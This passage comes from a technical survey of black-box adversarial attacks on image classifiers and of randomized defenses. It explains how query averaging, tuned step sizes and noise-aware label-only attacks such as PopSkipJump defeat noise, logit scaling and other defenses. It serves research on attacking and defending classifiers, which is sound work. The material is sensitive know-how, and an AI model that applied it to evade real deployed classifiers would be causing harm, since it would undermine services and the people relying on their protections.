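Most of the randomized defenses above give a new answer each time the attacker sends the same image. The attacker can therefore send each image several times and average the answers, which tends to cancel the random errors. Researchers call this expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker can also compare images that are further apart, because the true change in the loss is then larger relative to the noise. But repeated queries use up the query budget, and larger steps measure the slope less accurately.

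### The average answer is a fixed function

The case against randomized defenses is that a randomized model's average output for a given image does not change from query to query. These averages define a fixed classifier, which has adversarial examples of its own. An attacker can estimate this classifier's scores by repeating queries and averaging the results, as accurately as the query budget allows, and then run a standard attack on it, so on this view randomness only delays the attack.

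For several defenses, averaging the outputs gives the original classifier or one close to it. Noise on the logits averages to zero. Random Logit Scaling with the range 0.5 to 10 multiplies the logits by 5.25 on average, which keeps the classes in the same order. For noise on hidden features, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the average output equals the original model's output. Under that assumption, every adversarial example for the original model is also one for the defended model. They claim only that the attacker will have trouble finding one.

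Input noise is different because averaging over it smooths the classifier, which can remove some adversarial examples. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that if a share p of the noisy copies of an image get the same label, no change with an ℓ2 length below ν·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the majority label, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With ν = 0.02 and p = 99.9%, the guaranteed distance is 0.062. The usual limit of 0.05 per pixel value allows changes to a CIFAR-10 image with an ℓ2 length of up to 2.77, about 45 times as far. The smoothed classifier may be more robust than the guarantee, but there is little reason to expect this with noise so small.

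*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) made the argument prominent. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner treated randomness as one of several ways to hide useful gradients without removing adversarial examples, and they got around it by averaging the gradient over the random choices. Their attacker had the model's parameters and no limit on queries.

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, gave the attacker the same advantage against three defenses that randomize the input. The attacks defeated all three on ImageNet, but more noise slowed them down. Against a defense that adds noise to each pixel and then reduces the number of colors, the attack needed about 45 steps to raise the target class to an average probability of 0.6 when the noise was at most 0.1, and about 140 steps when it was at most 0.2. Without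 randomness, fewer than 20 steps raised the probability to 0.8. With randomness, the attacker also had to change the image more. Sharad and colleagues suggest that this may be enough protection when the attacker has little time or can make only small changes.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) are more pessimistic in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. They found that many defenses of this type contain too little randomness to stop even standard attacks that do no averaging. They also describe a trade-off in which training the model to tolerate the random changes makes those changes hinder the attacker less. This trade-off may be milder for query attacks on a model with input noise, because a model that tolerates noise lets the defender add more of it, and the error rate for a single comparison does not depend on how steep the loss is.

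### How many repeats an accurate comparison takes

With input noise, as shown earlier, the noise in one comparison is typically √2·ν/μ times as large as the true change in the loss. If the attacker sends both images M times and averages the answers, the noise shrinks by a factor of √M. The two are then equal in size when

M = 2(ν/μ)²

With ν = 0.02, this takes 800 repeats at μ = 0.001 and 8 at μ = 0.01, so taking steps ten times as large cuts the number of repeats by 99%. At μ = 0.05, the true change is larger than the noise even without repeats.

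At this level of accuracy, the attacker still gets the wrong sign in 25% of comparisons. Reducing the error rate to 10% takes about 9.5 times as many repeats, or 76 at μ = 0.01. More noise also requires more repeats: at ν = 0.05, which a fine-tuned model can tolerate, reaching the 25% error rate takes 50 repeats at μ = 0.01 instead of 8.

Square Attack tests an average of 115 images against an undefended ResNet-18. With 8 repeats per image, a search of that length uses 920 queries, well within the usual budget of 10,000. With 800 repeats it uses 92,000, which would have cost about $215 at the price Ilyas and colleagues reported. So whether the delay protects the model depends mostly on how large a step the attacker can take.

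For noise of size σ on each class score, the corresponding number of repeats is 4σ²/(μ‖∇f‖)², which is larger where the loss is flat.

### How large a step the attacker should take

Large steps would cost nothing if the loss were linear. In practice the slope changes along the way. Suppose that it changes at a rate c along the direction u, and that each returned loss contains a random error with a standard deviation of s. A comparison over a distance μ then has two errors. The curvature makes the measured slope wrong by cμ/2, and the noise adds an error with a typical size of √2·s/μ. The average squared error is

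c²μ²/4 + 2s²/μ²

The first part grows with the step and the second shrinks. The sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the best step:

μ* = 8^(1/4)·√(s/c) ≈ 1.68·√(s/c)

Moré and Wild (2012) derived the same rule in *Estimating Derivatives of Noisy Simulations*, for engineers who need slopes from noisy computer models. The rule also applies approximately to small input noise, with s = ν‖∇f‖.

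For example, if s = 0.01 and c = 25, the best step is 0.034, which gives a typical error of 0.6 in the slope. The error is 14 at μ = 0.001 and 1.3 at μ = 0.1. An attacker who kept the step at 0.001 would need to repeat each query about 570 times to do as well as one query per image at the best step.

Once the step size is well chosen, repeating queries reduces the error slowly. Averaging lowers the noise s, which also makes the best step smaller, so halving the error takes 16 repeats instead of the 4 needed if the loss were linear. NES needs 8 because it compares images on both sides of the current one, which cancels most of the error from curvature.

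The attacker does not know c or s but can find a good step by trial and error. Test results follow the same pattern as the formula. In Qin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, raising the step μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8% and that of Bandit from 5.0% to 25.7%. For Square Attack, they treat the size of the squares as the step, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 doubled the average number of queries. They conclude that attackers cannot overcome the noise by taking ever larger steps, and that defenders should add noise larger than the attacker's best step.

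Nguyen and colleagues tested smaller and larger attack steps on CIFAR-10. With input noise on VGG19, accuracy under NES was 93.4% at μ = 0.001, 89.5% at 0.01, 88.0% at 0.1 and 93.6% at 0.2, so the attack worked best at an intermediate step. For Square Attack against ViT, raising the square size from 0.1 to 0.3 cut accuracy from 69.3% to 47.1% with input noise and from 70.2% to 51.9% with feature noise. A defense tested at only one setting could therefore look about 20 points stronger than it is.

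### Why repeats help random search more than gradient estimation

An attacker who estimates gradients already averages over many directions, and this average also reduces the noise. Suppose the attacker can afford N comparisons and repeats each one M times, which leaves N/M different directions. For a linear loss and input noise, the average squared error of the gradient estimate is approximately

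(d‖∇f‖²/N)·(M + 2(ν/μ)²)

where d is the number of input values. The noise term depends on the total number of comparisons but not on how the attacker divides them. The other term grows with M, because repeats leave fewer directions. A new direction reduces the noise as much as a repeat does and also provides new information about the gradient, so repeating never helps this estimate.

Repeating queries hurts more when the step μ is larger. With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, ten repeats raise the sum in brackets only from 801 to 810, but with μ = 0.01 they double it from 9 to 18.

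A random search makes a decision after each comparison, so an error also affects later decisions. Square Attack, for example, stores the best loss it has measured so far. If the attacker tests 100 equally good images and each answer has a random error of size s, the stored loss will be about 2.5s below the true loss. Averaging ten answers per image reduces this gap to about 0.8s.

Qin and colleagues tested repeated queries within a fixed budget of 10,000. The defender's noise was ν = 0.02, and the gradient attacks used μ = 0.001. The table gives attack failure rates. ZO-signSGD is a gradient attack similar to NES, and ECO is a search-based attack.

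| Attack | CIFAR-10: 1 query per image | 5 queries | 10 queries | ImageNet: 1 query per image | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| ZO-signSGD | 49.3% | 44.8% | 42.1% | 82.5% | 84.2% | 86.1% |
| Bandit | 69.6% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 52.3% | 49.0% |
| Square Attack | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% | 22.4% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 45.6% | 43.1% |
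| SimBA | 65.0% | 46.7% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 87.8% | 86.9% |
| ECO | 72.0% | 76.1% | 79.3% | 66.6% | 67.8% | 69.2% |

Ten repeats cut Square Attack's failure rate by more than half on both datasets but changed NES's by only a few points, as the calculation predicts. Bandit estimates gradients but benefited anyway, probably because each of its updates uses only two queries. ECO does not fit the explanation, because it is a search-based attack and repeats made it worse on both datasets.

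Qin and colleagues also let the query budget grow with the number of repeats. With ten repeats and up to 100,000 queries, NES still failed on 69.1% of the ImageNet images. They take this as evidence that averaging has a limited effect, but the attack used a step of 0.001, which is a poor choice because a single comparison then needs 800 repeats before the true change matches the noise. When they also tuned the step, in the ResNet-50 test described earlier, NES failed on only 24.5% of images.

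Each additional repeat removes less noise than the one before, as with any average. Going from one query to five removes 55% of the noise, and going from five to ten removes only another 13% of the original amount.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same difference between attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy under attack, so higher is better for the defender.

| Attack and defense | No repeats, 1,000 queries | 5 repeats, 1,000 queries | 10 repeats, 1,000 queries | 5 repeats, 5,000 queries | 10 repeats, 10,000 queries |
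|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, input noise | 52.9% | 42.0% | 35.0% | 34.8% | 13.3% |
| Square Attack, feature noise | 54.5% | 45.1% | 37.3% | 40.4% | 21.1% |
| NES, input noise | 92.4% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 91.3% | 90.7% |
| NES, feature noise | 91.8% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| SignHunter, input noise | 29.9% | 17.6% | 21.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| SignHunter, feature noise | 35.1% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 16.4% | 11.3% |

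Even with 1,000 queries, Square Attack did better when it tested 100 images ten times each than when it tested 1,000 images once. SignHunter did best with five repeats, since ten left it too few decisions. Repeats made an even larger difference with 10,000 queries. Using ten repeats, Square Attack cut accuracy to 13.3% with input noise and 21.1% with feature noise, compared with 48.8% and 52.8% without repeats. The two defenses had nearly the same clean accuracy. Feature noise still protected more images than input noise, but neither protected most of them.

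### Whether theory limits what averaging can do

Qin and colleagues support their view of averaging with a second convergence theorem. Theorem 2 bounds the attacker's error when the attacker averages M repeats. Besides the limit L₀ on how fast the loss changes, it assumes that the gradient changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance. The part of the bound that depends on the noise is

L₀²L₁d²·(1/2 + 2ν²/(μ²M)) + ν²L₀L₁²d^(5/2)/μ + ν⁴L₁³d³(M + 1)/(2μ²M)

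As M grows without limit, this approaches

(L₁d²/2)·(L₀ + ν²L₁√d/μ)²

Without noise it would be (L₁d²/2)·L₀². The bound therefore includes a penalty that remains however many times the attacker repeats a query, and Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging can improve an attack only to a limited extent.

The penalty seems to come from a loose bound in the proof. With unlimited repeats, the attacker sees the exact values of the average loss, f_ν. For any one draw of the noise v, the images x + μu + νv and x + νv are a distance μ‖u‖ apart, so their losses differ by at most L₀μ‖u‖. Averaging over v cannot increase this difference, so the limit L₀ also holds for the average loss, and the same reasoning applied to gradients shows that L₁ does too. The attacker is in effect attacking an undefended function that satisfies the original assumptions, so the bound without noise should apply.

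The penalty seems to come from a proof that replaces the average loss with the true loss at both images. The two losses can differ by up to ν²L₁d/2 at each image, so the proof must allow for a total error of ν²L₁d. Dividing this by the typical step length, μ√d, gives ν²L₁√d/μ, exactly the extra term in the bound. But the differences at two nearby images are almost the same, so most of this error cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other.

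Even if the penalty is correct, Theorem 2 is consistent with the claim that enough repeated queries recover the average classifier. The theorem is another upper bound, so Fu and colleagues' objection to the theory of input noise applies here too.

### Repeats against four kinds of randomness

Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging against Random Logit Scaling and against noise on the input, logits and features. They ran Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 2,000 images. They allowed 1,000 attack steps regardless of the number of repeats, so five repeats could use 5,000 queries and ten could use 10,000. The table gives attack success rates, and its last column gives the average number of queries for successful attacks at ten repeats.

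| Defense | 1 query per image | 5 queries | 10 queries | Average queries at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 56.76% | 77.36% | 82.70% | 1,829 |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 57.01% | 67.19% | 74.17% | 2,458 |
| Logit noise, σ = 1 | 56.51% | 66.41% | 69.91% | 2,380 |
| Feature noise | 58.90% | 66.81% | 71.59% | 3,539 |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.48% | 50.50% | 55.48% | 5,164 |
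| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 100 | 35.97% | 42.79% | 44.94% | 1,349 |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.34% | 41.22% | 42.53% | 362 |

Because the number of attack steps stays the same, the increases show how much the attacker gains from more accurate answers. Ten repeats added 26 percentage points against the smaller input noise but only 6 against the widest range of Random Logit Scaling.

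The table does not show whether repeats are the best use of 10,000 queries. The test of different query budgets mentioned earlier used no repeats, and at 10,000 queries its success rates against the two levels of input noise were 86.4% and 73.6%, close to the rates with ten repeats. But the two sets of results are hard to compare, because that test also gave 76.1% for the smaller noise at 1,000 queries, where the table has 56.8%. The tests by Nguyen and colleagues are clearer on this point, and in them repeats were a much better use of queries.

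With 25 repeats, the success rates rose to 97.0% and 94.9% against input noise, 87.2% against logit noise and 84.9% against feature noise. Square Attack had succeeded on every image against the undefended model, so averaging removed nearly all the protection from input noise. At 100 repeats, the rates against input noise fell back to about 84%, probably because the repeats left too few queries for trying new changes.

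Random Logit Scaling also weakened under repeated queries. At 25 repeats, the attack succeeded on 62.5% of images with the narrowest range and 75.7% with the widest. At 100 repeats, the rates were 74.1% with the narrowest and 73.2% with the widest. Dashtbani and colleagues argue that a wider range forces the attacker to use more repeats. The results for ten repeats support this, but those for 25 and 100 do not.

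If the service returns logits, a wider range may add little protection, because the attacker's difficulty depends on how much the multiplier varies relative to its average. Its standard deviation is 52% of the average for the range 0.5 to 10 and 58% for 0.5 to 1,000. The attacker must average about 49 repeats for the first range and 60 for the second before a 10% drop in the margin is as large as the typical remaining noise. If the service returns probabilities, averaging works less well against the wide range, because most of the returned probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

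An attacker who receives logits can repeat a query and use the largest margin instead of the average. The multiplier never exceeds 10 in the narrow range, so the largest of several margins soon approaches ten times the true one. With 25 repeats, the largest margin varies by about 3.6% from one batch to the next, compared with 10.4% for the average. None of the tests above used this method, so the measured success rates may understate what an attacker can achieve with repeats.

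Dashtbani and colleagues concede that enough repeated queries can remove the effect of the scaling, but argue that an attack then needs more queries and is easier to detect.

Repeating a query only wastes queries when a defense always gives the same answer to the same input. In Square Attacks on ViT-B/16, Javeri and colleagues sent each image ten times and averaged the answers. The success rate fell from 26.7% to 21.9% against AAA-sine and from 33.8% to 24.0% against Gradient Confusion Defense. Against Random Logit Scaling, the averaging attack succeeded on 36.2% of images, the highest rate of the three.

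### Noise tied to the input

A defender could make a randomized defense immune to repeated queries of the same image by computing the noise from the image and a secret key. The same image would always get the same noise, and the attacker could not predict the noise for a new image. A design like that of Sharad and colleagues would need only a small change, since it already generates its noise from a secret key but draws a new key for every query.

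The attacker can average over near-duplicates of an image, which works even against a defense that chooses its model from the exact input. Changing one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step typically alters the loss by about 0.00007‖∇f‖, while the new noise, at ν = 0.02, alters it by about 0.02‖∇f‖, or some 280 times as much. The average over near-duplicates is therefore almost the same as the average over true repeats. There are more than 6,000 ways to change a single value by one step, and millions of ways to change two. NES doesn't need these added changes because it already sends a different image with each query.

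The defender could give all very similar images the same noise, for example by calculating it from rounded pixel values. But if two images get the same noise, it largely cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other, and it cancels completely if it was added to the scores. The defender therefore needs the noise to differ between images one attack step apart. The attacker can then average the noise away by querying near-duplicates that are less than one step apart but still far enough apart to get different noise.

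Tying the noise to the input also means that an image that gets a wrong label once gets it every time. If the noise changes an image's label with 2% probability, an attacker who tries near-duplicates will find a reliably mislabeled one after about 50 queries on average, without using the scores.

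## How attacks that use only the predicted label fare

An attacker who doesn't trust the scores can ignore them and use only the predicted label. Defenses that change scores but never labels have no effect on such an attack. Random noise does affect it, because noise sometimes changes the label. Researchers disagree about how many extra queries the attacker needs to cope with the wrong labels.

### How HopSkipJump follows the boundary

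Far from the decision boundary, a small change to the image leaves the label the same, so the attacker learns nothing about the slope. At the boundary, even a tiny change can alter the label. Decision-based attacks therefore send most of their queries there. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed one that moves along the boundary toward the original image:

1. The attacker finds a misclassified starting image. For an untargeted attack, this means mixing random noise into the original until the label changes. For a targeted attack, it is any image of the target class.
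2. The attacker bisects the line between this image and the original. If the midpoint is misclassified, it replaces the misclassified end of the line, and otherwise it replaces the other end. Repeated halving leads to a misclassified image right next to the boundary.
3. The attacker moves this image a small distance δ in many random directions and queries each result. Directions that keep the wrong label count as +1 and the rest as −1. The average of the directions, weighted by these signs, points roughly at right angles to the boundary, away from the original class.
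4. The attacker takes a step in that direction, halving it if necessary until the new image is misclassified, and goes back to step 2.

The attacker samples 100 directions in the first round and 100·√t in round t. Bisection takes far fewer queries. At the recommended precision for ℓ2 attacks, it needs 18 halvings on CIFAR-10 and 26 on ImageNet.

In the two-pixel example, both pixels of the original are 0.50, the margin loss is 0.100 and the gradient is (2, −1). The attacker starts from a misclassified image with pixel values of 0.40 and 0.45. Bisecting between this image and the original reaches the boundary at 0.433 and 0.467, an ℓ2 distance of 0.075 from the original. By querying the labels of enough nearby images, the attacker finds that the best direction lowers the first pixel twice as fast as it raises the second. A step of 0.075 in that direction gives 0.367 and 0.500. A second bisection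 ends at 0.450 and 0.500, which is 0.050 from the original and close to the minimum distance of 0.045.

Unlike Square Attack, HopSkipJump starts with an adversarial example and repeatedly reduces its distance from the original input. It succeeds once that distance falls below the limit, which is usually 0.05. The table gives the median ℓ∞ distance that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured on undefended ResNets.

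| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

### Defenses that never change the label

AAA, Random Logit Scaling, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion Defense all leave the predicted class unchanged. HopSkipJump therefore receives the same labels as it would from the undefended model and finds the same adversarial examples with the same number of queries. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that Random Logit Scaling is not effective against decision-based attacks.

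Nguyen and colleagues confirmed on CIFAR-10 that AAA does not protect against SignFlip, a decision-based attack that alternately shrinks the change to the image and reverses the sign of randomly chosen parts of it. Accuracy under attack was 20.5% for an undefended ResNet-50 and 20.4% with AAA. For VGG19, it was 6.4% without AAA and 5.7% with it.

Dashtbani and colleagues reply that they defend against score-based attacks because these attacks are the greater threat, needing only dozens of queries while decision-based attacks need thousands. The figures only partly support this. Square Attack averaged only 74 queries on an undefended ImageNet model, but NES averaged 1,406. HopSkipJump's median distance on ImageNet had fallen to 0.057 after 1,000 queries. If it kept falling at a steady rate, it reached the limit of 0.05 after about 1,200 queries, roughly 16 times Square Attack's average.

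Byun and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack more directly, running both on the same 250 ImageNet images with the same ℓ2 limit. After 5,000 queries, the decision-based attack HopSkipJump had succeeded on 64.0% of the images, compared with 94.0% for Bandit and 94.8% for SimBA-DCT, which are score-based. After 20,000, HopSkipJump had succeeded on 99.6%, more than any of the score-based attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that another decision-based attack, RayS, was more effective than the score-based attacks they tested. RayS searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest and rejects most candidate directions with a single query.

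A gap of this size offers little protection. At the prices that Ilyas and colleagues reported, an attack of 1,200 queries would have been free. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright note that Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so the attack would have taken less than a minute.

Label-only attacks are more relevantly compared with score-based attacks on a defended model, because an attacker who finds the scores useless can switch to labels. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 45.8% of images against AAA-sine with 10,000 queries. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump brought about 70% of its adversarial examples within 8/255 (0.031) of the original, well inside the limit used for Square Attack. The models and images differ, but the gap is large, and a defense that leaves labels unchanged cannot reduce HopSkipJump's result.

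Targeted attacks are the main exception. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's targeted examples on ImageNet still had a median distance of 0.091, almost twice the usual limit. Misleading scores may therefore give useful protection to a service that needs to defend only against targeted attacks on large images. But returning only labels would give the same protection, so altering the scores makes sense only if honest users need scores of some kind.

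### Why one wrong label can ruin a bisection

Bisection discards half of the remaining line after every answer and never returns to it. Suppose the boundary lies 30% of the way from the original to the misclassified image. The model would normally misclassify the midpoint, but noise makes it return the original label. The attacker then searches only the far half of the line, where every image is misclassified, and ends up at the midpoint instead of the boundary. All the images nearby have the same wrong label, so the attacker learns nothing about the boundary's direction in the next step.

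If 5% of answers are wrong at random, a binary search of 18 steps has a 60% chance of at least one wrong answer. Input noise, by contrast, rarely changes labels far from the boundary but makes them almost random close to it.

Noise gives the defender the same kind of advantage against decision-based attacks as against score-based ones, because a decision-based attacker stays close to the decision boundary, where ordinary images seldom lie. In CIFAR-10 tests by Byun and colleagues, noise of 0.01 changed the label on 19% to 39% of queries during four decision-based attacks, compared with about 2% for ordinary images.

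### Noise against standard label-only attacks

The next table gives the success rates of these attacks, with up to 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 20,000 on ImageNet. The Boundary Attack, which preceded HopSkipJump, follows a random walk along the decision boundary. Sign-OPT estimates how the distance to the boundary changes with direction, and GeoDA treats the boundary as locally flat.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: no defense | Noise of 0.001 | Noise of 0.01 | ImageNet: no defense | Noise of 0.001 | Noise of 0.01 |
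|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 84.6% | 61.3% | 20.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Sign-OPT | 91.2% | 23.4% | 22.8% | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 89.2% | 81.9% | 22.7% | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% |
| GeoDA | 76.5% | 12.2% | 12.4% | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% |

Noise of 0.01 stopped most of the attacks and was more reliable against them than against Square Attack. These figures also apply to Qin and colleagues' Random Noise Defense, which works the same way. The smaller noise was much less reliable and hardly weakened HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10.

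In the SignFlip tests by Nguyen and colleagues, adding noise to the input raised accuracy under attack from 20.5% to 85.5% on ResNet-50 and from 6.4% to 86.0% on VGG19. Adding noise to hidden features raised it to 82.5% and 76.5%, respectively. On VGG19, feature noise had worked better than input noise against Square Attack, but it was clearly worse against SignFlip, even though both kinds of noise reduced the network's clean accuracy by about three percentage points.

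Nguyen and colleagues explain the protection with a short approximation. Suppose that the closest boundary found so far is at a distance r, and that the boundary in a new direction is at a distance g. The attacker tests the new direction by querying the image at distance r along it. The margin loss there is approximately

(r − g)·(slope along the new direction) + noise

The slope is negative, so without noise the label is wrong exactly when the new boundary is closer. If r and g are nearly equal, the noise determines the label. The attacker then wastes queries on a worse direction or discards a better one.

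Byun and colleagues also tried to counter the noise by repeating each HopSkipJump query on CIFAR-10 and using the most common label. The table gives the attack's success rates against noise of 0.01, by total number of queries.

| Total queries | No repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | not reported | not reported |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | not reported |
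| 100,000 | 30.1% | not reported | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | not reported | not reported | 46.6% |

Voting raised the success rate by half with 200,000 queries, so their conclusion that it does not help on an equal budget holds only for the smaller budgets. The share of changed labels rose from 19% without repeats to 41% with 20 repeats. They take this as a sign that voting fails to remove the noise, but a more likely reason is that a more accurate search stays closer to the boundary, where labels change most often. Voting did little for Sign-OPT and GeoDA, whose success rates stayed at about 22% and 12% with ten repeats and 100,000 queries.

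Region-based classification samples many random points around each image and returns the most common label among them, which removes most of the randomness from the answer. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright found that HopSkipJump's bisection was unstable against this defense until they made it stop earlier. The attack then succeeded on 82% of MNIST images within 2,000 queries at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Against an adversarially trained model, it succeeded on only 11% after 50,000 queries.

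### PopSkipJump

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) redesigns HopSkipJump for classifiers whose predicted labels vary randomly. It measures the noise and adjusts the number of queries to it. Majority voting, by contrast, repeats every query the same number of times, even though some answers matter more than others and some parts of the image space are noisier.

The attack begins with a model of how the label behaves along the line that the attacker wants to bisect. Let x be the position on this line, from 0 at the misclassified image to 1 at the original. The probability that the classifier returns the original label is

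P(original label) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(s(x − z)), where σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−4y))

This curve is S-shaped and centered at the boundary z, where the original label has probability 1/2. The parameter s sets how sharply the probability changes there, and ε is the share of answers that are wrong even far from the boundary. With ε = 0 and an infinitely large s, the curve becomes the sudden jump of an ordinary classifier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted the probabilities for two networks and found this shape on almost every image they checked.

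The attacker doesn't know z, s or ε, and starts by treating a wide range of values as equally likely. Each time, the attacker queries the point on the line that would, on average, give the most information about these unknowns (the highest mutual information between them and the answer), then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. Without noise, the most informative point is the middle of the remaining interval, so the method reduces to bisection.

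With noise, the attacker can never rule out any part of the line. Suppose the boundary is sharp, 5% of labels are wrong, and the boundary is equally likely to be in either half of the line. After one query at the midpoint, the less likely half still has a 5% chance of containing the boundary, and later answers that contradict the first can raise that chance. The attacker stops searching the line when ten more queries there would save no more than about ten queries in the next step.

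That next step estimates the boundary's direction, and it uses over 100 times as many queries as the search along the line. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measure the quality of the estimate by C, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions. For a sharp, flat boundary and a constant share p of flipped labels, their formula becomes

C ≈ 1/√(1 + (π/2)·(d − 1)/(n·(1 − 2p)²))

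where d is the number of input values and n is the number of directions sampled. With the 100 directions of HopSkipJump's first round, C is only 0.14 on CIFAR-10 even without noise. The attack can work with such a poor estimate because it makes many small corrections.

PopSkipJump calculates the C that HopSkipJump would achieve without noise and solves the formula for the n that gives the same C at the measured noise level. It also samples much farther from the boundary, because labels are more reliable there. On MNIST, the sampling distance is 28% of the current distance to the original, compared with about 0.1% in HopSkipJump.

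### How PopSkipJump performed

In the simplest test, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced a fixed share of the labels returned by an MNIST classifier with random wrong ones. Each cell in the table gives the median distance of the adversarial examples from the original images, as a multiple of HopSkipJump's distance without noise, followed by the median number of queries.

| Labels replaced | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, 3 repeats | Boundary Attack, 3 repeats |
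|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 / 14,270 | 1.00 / 12,844 | 0.97 / 38,532 | 0.80 / 82,665 |
| 5% | 1.03 / 17,856 | 3.54 / 13,333 | 1.23 / 42,009 | 25.6 / 82,716 |
| 10% | 1.07 / 17,931 | 6.02 / 13,108 | 2.16 / 40,813 | 26.1 / 82,677 |

Replacing one label in 20 more than tripled the size of the change to the input that HopSkipJump needed. PopSkipJump was almost unaffected and used 25% more queries. Repeating each query three times and taking the majority answer was not enough for HopSkipJump. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is still wrong 2.8% of the time, so about a third of MNIST bisections contain an error.

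Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then tested four other sources of randomness on 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10:

- drawing the label at random according to the model's probabilities
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network for each query
- random noise on the input
- random cropping and resizing

After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's median distance was nearly the same for every kind and level of noise. It was also about equal to HopSkipJump's median distance on the model without noise. HopSkipJump failed even at low noise levels. On a smaller sample with randomly drawn labels, PopSkipJump also matched white-box attacks that used the true gradients.

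Dropout resembles switching among many related models, so the result suggests that moving-target defenses may be vulnerable too. If the defender picks a model at random for each query, the probability of the original label falls in steps as the image crosses each model's boundary. PopSkipJump would look for the point where half of the answers are wrong. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues mention changing classifiers as a possible source of noise but did not test a pool of separately trained models.

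HopSkipJump with majority voting needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to perform equally well against randomly drawn labels. Much of this difference came from HopSkipJump's tiny sampling distance, since using PopSkipJump's larger distance improved it greatly. The formula for n, the number of directions, may matter less, because the distance reached with a given total number of queries hardly changed when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied n by up to five in the noise-free attack.

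### What flipped labels cost the attacker

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that randomized defenses offer almost no extra robustness against decision-based attacks. This is true of the size of the change the attacker eventually needs to make to the image, but they also report that an attack could take a million queries at high noise levels, 100 times the usual budget. At the rate limit mentioned earlier, that would have taken more than nine hours per image. Those who add noise to their models mostly claim only that it makes attacks take longer.

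The formula for C shows how the cost grows. If a label is flipped with probability p, a correct answer contributes +1 with probability 1 − p and −1 with probability p, so its average value shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2p. The random scatter of the answers stays about the same and, as before, averaging shrinks it only with the square root of their number. To restore the original accuracy, the attacker must therefore multiply the number of queries by

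1/(1 − 2p)²

This factor is 1.6 at p = 0.1, 4 at p = 0.25, 25 at p = 0.4 and 2,500 at p = 0.49. The defender therefore gains little until labels near the boundary are close to random. Flipping a quarter of all labels would ruin the service for honest users and only quadruple the number of queries the attacker needs.

Input noise is a better bargain because it flips labels mainly near the boundary, but there the flip rate depends on how far away the attacker samples. For a flat boundary, the same reasoning gives a factor of

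1 + (ν/μ)²

where ν is the defender's noise and μ = δ/√d is the attacker's typical change to each pixel value. The ratio that governs score-based attacks therefore governs this one too. Suppose that the current image is at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a CIFAR-10 original and that ν = 0.01. With HopSkipJump's recommended sampling distance, 1/3,072 of the distance to the original, the factor is about 2.9 million. With a sampling distance of one-fifth, it is about 9.

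Byun and colleagues' strong results for input noise may therefore depend on attacks that sample too close to the boundary. HopSkipJump fooled their undefended CIFAR-10 model on 86.4% of images within 2,000 queries at an ℓ2 limit of 1. Nine times as many queries would be 18,000, which is over the usual query budget but still practical. This estimate assumes that the bisection also works despite the noise and that the boundary is flat over the larger sampling distance. The multiplier rises steeply as the image approaches the original, to about 190 at a distance of 0.2, so noise is most useful when only very small changes would go unnoticed.

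The later tests by Nguyen and colleagues do not overturn PopSkipJump's result, because the group ran SignFlip and RayS without adjusting them for noise and used repeated queries only in score-based attacks. The high accuracies they report under SignFlip show how well noise works against an attacker who doesn't adjust for it.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest a defense that would obstruct all decision-based attacks, including those that allow for noise. These attacks rely on labels for inputs near the decision boundary, so the service could limit queries there or label low-confidence inputs "unknown". The attacker would then have to cross a wide band around the boundary without learning which wrong class lies beyond it. Honest users with ambiguous images would also get no answer.

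## Whether misleading scores can be decoded

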